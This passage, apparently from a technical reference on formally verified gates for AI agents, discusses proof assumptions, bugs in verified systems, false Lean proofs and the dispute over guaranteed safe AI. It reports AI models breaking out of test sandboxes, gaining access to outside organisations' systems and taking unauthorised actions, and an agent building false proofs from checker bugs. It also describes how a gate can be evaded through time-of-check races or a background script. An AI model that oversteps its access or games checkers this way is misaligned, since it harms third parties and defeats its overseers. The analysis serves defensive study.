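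| Configuration | every deployment goes through the gate | someone starts the agent with the hook switched off |
| Environment model | only the agent changes the code | a colleague merges a change after the approval |

The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel. The proof assumes that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that any devices that can write to memory directly are absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, so it doesn't cover timing channels. On some processors, the compiler doesn't have to be assumed correct, because a separate tool verifies the machine code.

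A reviewer can use a list like this to decide where to look. Without the proof, the reviewer would have to consider the whole kernel.

### Where bugs turn up in verified software

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16:

- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
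- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

They found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching. In four comparable systems without proofs, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. (The unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, so the totals aren't directly comparable.)

Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference by redundancy. A verified part can break a proved property only if it contains a bug and a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it, while a bug in the unverified shim layer can do so alone. In Verdi, for instance, a client could put a line break and a second command inside an argument, and the server executed both commands. In another bug, if the operating system temporarily couldn't open the file with the saved data during crash recovery,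 the server treated the file as missing and answered as if earlier operations had never happened.

A proof about the automaton covers no part of the similar layer in an agent's gate, which consists of the hook, the code that turns tool calls into predicates, and the storage for counters.

Tests of C compilers gave a similar result. Csmith generates random C programs, and its developers used it to test 11 compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. According to Fonseca and colleagues, these tests found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. None of the 11 was in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although the other compilers had many bugs in theirs. Some were in CompCert's unverified front end. Others came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that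 were correct in the model but impossible on the real chip, and the assembler rejected them.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in the language Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library in April 2026. A Claude agent, which had not been told that the code was verified, ran the library on about 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a crash in the archive reader, about which nothing had been proved, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size that a program requests. If a file gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then reads far more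 data into the allocated space than it can hold.

The pattern is less clear in cryptography. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by libcrux's developer Cryspen, is more favourable. It reports that over a decade, bugs repeatedly appeared in wrappers and interface code "while large verified components have remained bug-free". Kobeissi's four vulnerabilities are exceptions to this claim if specifications count as part of the verified component, as they do for Kobeissi.

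The translation from code to model can also go wrong. The tool hax translates Rust programs into F*, where people prove properties of them. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three kinds of gap between the Rust code and the F* version. Users run the Rust code, so a proof about the F* version may not apply to their program.

### False proofs that the checker accepted

seL4's developers consider an error in their proof checker very unlikely and advise people to worry about the other assumptions first. They use a checker called Isabelle. Events in 2026 make the same advice harder to accept for Lean, at least when the author of a proof may be trying to cheat.

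On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

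A second, independently written checker helps but doesn't give complete protection. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the checker nanoda did not have this bug, but a malicious proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. The next month's release notes, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), describe a different kernel bug that nanoda did share. They also describe one that OpenAI's internal models helped find and that an OpenAI agent then used to build two false proofs.

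In September a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem passed Lean's checks without exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the starting position was enormous, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both could derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and the list for this proof included an extra axiom, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

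Triggering most of these bugs takes a carefully constructed proof, so they pose little risk to someone writing an honest one. The risk is greater when a language model writes the proof and its training rewards acceptance by the checker, because that training reinforces any proof that passes, valid or not. Something similar could happen with VeriGuard, where a language model revises policy code until the verifier accepts it.

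Verification tools can also fail by accident. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so if the prover crashed, the tool missed the error and reported success, even for programs that were plainly wrong. Agent-C handles this case better because it blocks the call if its solver, Z3, returns no answer.

### When the code changes after the check

Kamath and colleagues' proof of compliance assumes that no other process modifies the tools' state. This assumption matters for the fingerprint version of R2, for example, which allows a deployment only if the current code matches a version that a human approved.

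Let a1 and b7 be the fingerprints of two versions of the code:

| Moment | Agent and Agent-C | Colleague | Current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent asks a human, who approves a1 | | a1 |
| 2 | the agent proposes deploy(billing), and Agent-C reads the fingerprint | | a1 |
| 3 | Z3 finds that the fingerprint matches the approval | | a1 |
| 4 | | merges a change | b7 |
| 5 | the deployment tool fetches the current code and puts it live | | b7 |

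The check passes, and code that nobody approved goes live. The theorem still holds because it applies only to the recorded trace, which satisfies the rule. Agent-C stores each call with the state it read beforehand, so the trace contains a deployment with fingerprint a1. An auditor who replays the log will find no violation either.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. How often it happens by chance depends on the length of the gap. If colleagues merge changes at random moments, six times an hour on average, the probability of a merge during a gap of t seconds is

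1 − e^(−6t/3600)

The probability is about 0.08% for a gap of half a second and about 18% for a gap of two minutes, which is Agent-C's time limit for one Z3 call. The gap also includes the time the deployment tool takes to fetch the code. These probabilities don't apply if an attacker can choose the moment.

Reading the fingerprint again just before the deployment would shorten the gap but not close it. The team could lock the repository from the check until the deployment tool has fetched the code, but colleagues would have to wait. A better solution is to include the version in the call, as in deploy(billing, a1), and have the tool fetch exactly that version, so that a later merge makes no difference. The deployment tool must then be trusted to deploy the version in the call.

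R1 has the same problem with links. The gate resolves tmp/out to a harmless folder and allows a write there, but another process redirects the link to /prod before the write happens. The agent can cause this itself by starting a background script that changes the link after the check. The remedy is to open the file once, check the open file, and write to it.

### The test that was connected to the internet

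A false assumption about the environment caused real break-ins in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained access to three organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic explained that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The misconfiguration was in a test environment run by another company, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

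In the notation of this reference, the tests were acceptable as long as

∀x G(attack(x) → simulated(x))

If no connection ever leaves the test environment (G ¬internet), every system the model can reach is simulated, and nobody has to check individual attacks. The rule then depends entirely on this assumption. When the assumption failed, nothing else enforced the rule. A contract with this assumption would still have counted as fulfilled, because such a contract requires nothing when its assumption is false.

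Finding the consequences afterwards took a lot of work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic missed a fourth incident when it first searched 141,000 transcripts, and later widened the search to 481 million.

Testing the assumption would have taken less work. Before each run, software could try to reach an outside address and abort if it succeeded. Fonseca and colleagues recommend the same approach for verified systems, and their toolkit, which tests the trusted parts but not the verified code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs they report. A team with a gate could begin each session by attempting an unapproved deployment of a dummy service. If the deployment goes through, the hook is probably switched off.

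A test at the start doesn't cover changes during the run. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and that environment might well have passed such a test beforehand. Incidents of this kind don't always involve a false assumption. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately given it access to.

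### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than a gate. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide three things:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
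- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be a probability, for instance that the chance of harm is at most ε. But the bound depends on the world model. Let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that makes the bound invalid. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If δ is 1%, lowering ε from one in a million to one in a billion changes almost nothing.

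Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that δ can't be made small for the dangers that matter most. A proof gives certainty about symbols, and whether it applies to the world is a separate question. Systems such as human bodies and societies are too complex to model accurately, and even a perfect model would need precise data about the current state of the world, which nobody can collect. Dickson also doubts that AI progress will remove these obstacles in time.

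On the last point, AI has become far better at proofs since 2024. Trail of Bits mention Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes 13 million lines of Lean. This progress weakens any objection based on how much work proofs take, but it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because neither Fermat's theorem nor lean-zip requires a model of the physical world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), written by a co-author of the proposal, argues that the proposal only ever promised guarantees relative to a model, not certainty about the world. It adds that the model doesn't have to be complete and can be conservative, leaving open whatever the modellers don't know.

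A model M with more traces is more likely to include every trace of the real system S, which makes the inclusion traces(S) ⊆ traces(M) easier to justify. The proof about the gate already uses such a model, since it allows the language model to make any call. However, the added traces mean that some rules, such as R3, no longer hold in M.

This is also where the two sides really disagree. Suppose someone wants to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful. If the world model places no limits on what a DNA sequence can do, the claim is unprovable. If the model excludes some effects, someone has to justify excluding them on biological grounds, and a mistake could be disastrous. Ammann's reply works when a model can allow enough possibilities to be trusted and still exclude enough to prove something useful. That is often possible for software, but it seems a long way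 off for biology.

Dickson's objections therefore affect a narrow rule much less than a broad one:

| Objection | R1: the agent never writes under /prod | "The agent never harms a customer" |
|---|---|---|
| A proof is about symbols | applies, but the team can list and test most of the assumptions | applies, and nobody can list all the assumptions |
| The world is too complex to model | hardly applies, because people designed file systems and wrote down how they work | applies, because customers use the service in ways that nobody can fully describe |
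| Nobody can measure the present state | hardly applies, because software can read the links and shared drives exactly | applies, because harm depends on each customer's circumstances |

seL4 accepts the objection about symbols, and its page warns that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need other kinds of checking. For R1, someone has to confirm that the gate is running, that it is on every route to /prod, and that no other process can redirect a write.

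R2 belongs partly in each column. A proof can cover whether the approval came after the last edit, because both are events in software. The gate has no predicate for whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the code, so the proof can't cover that.
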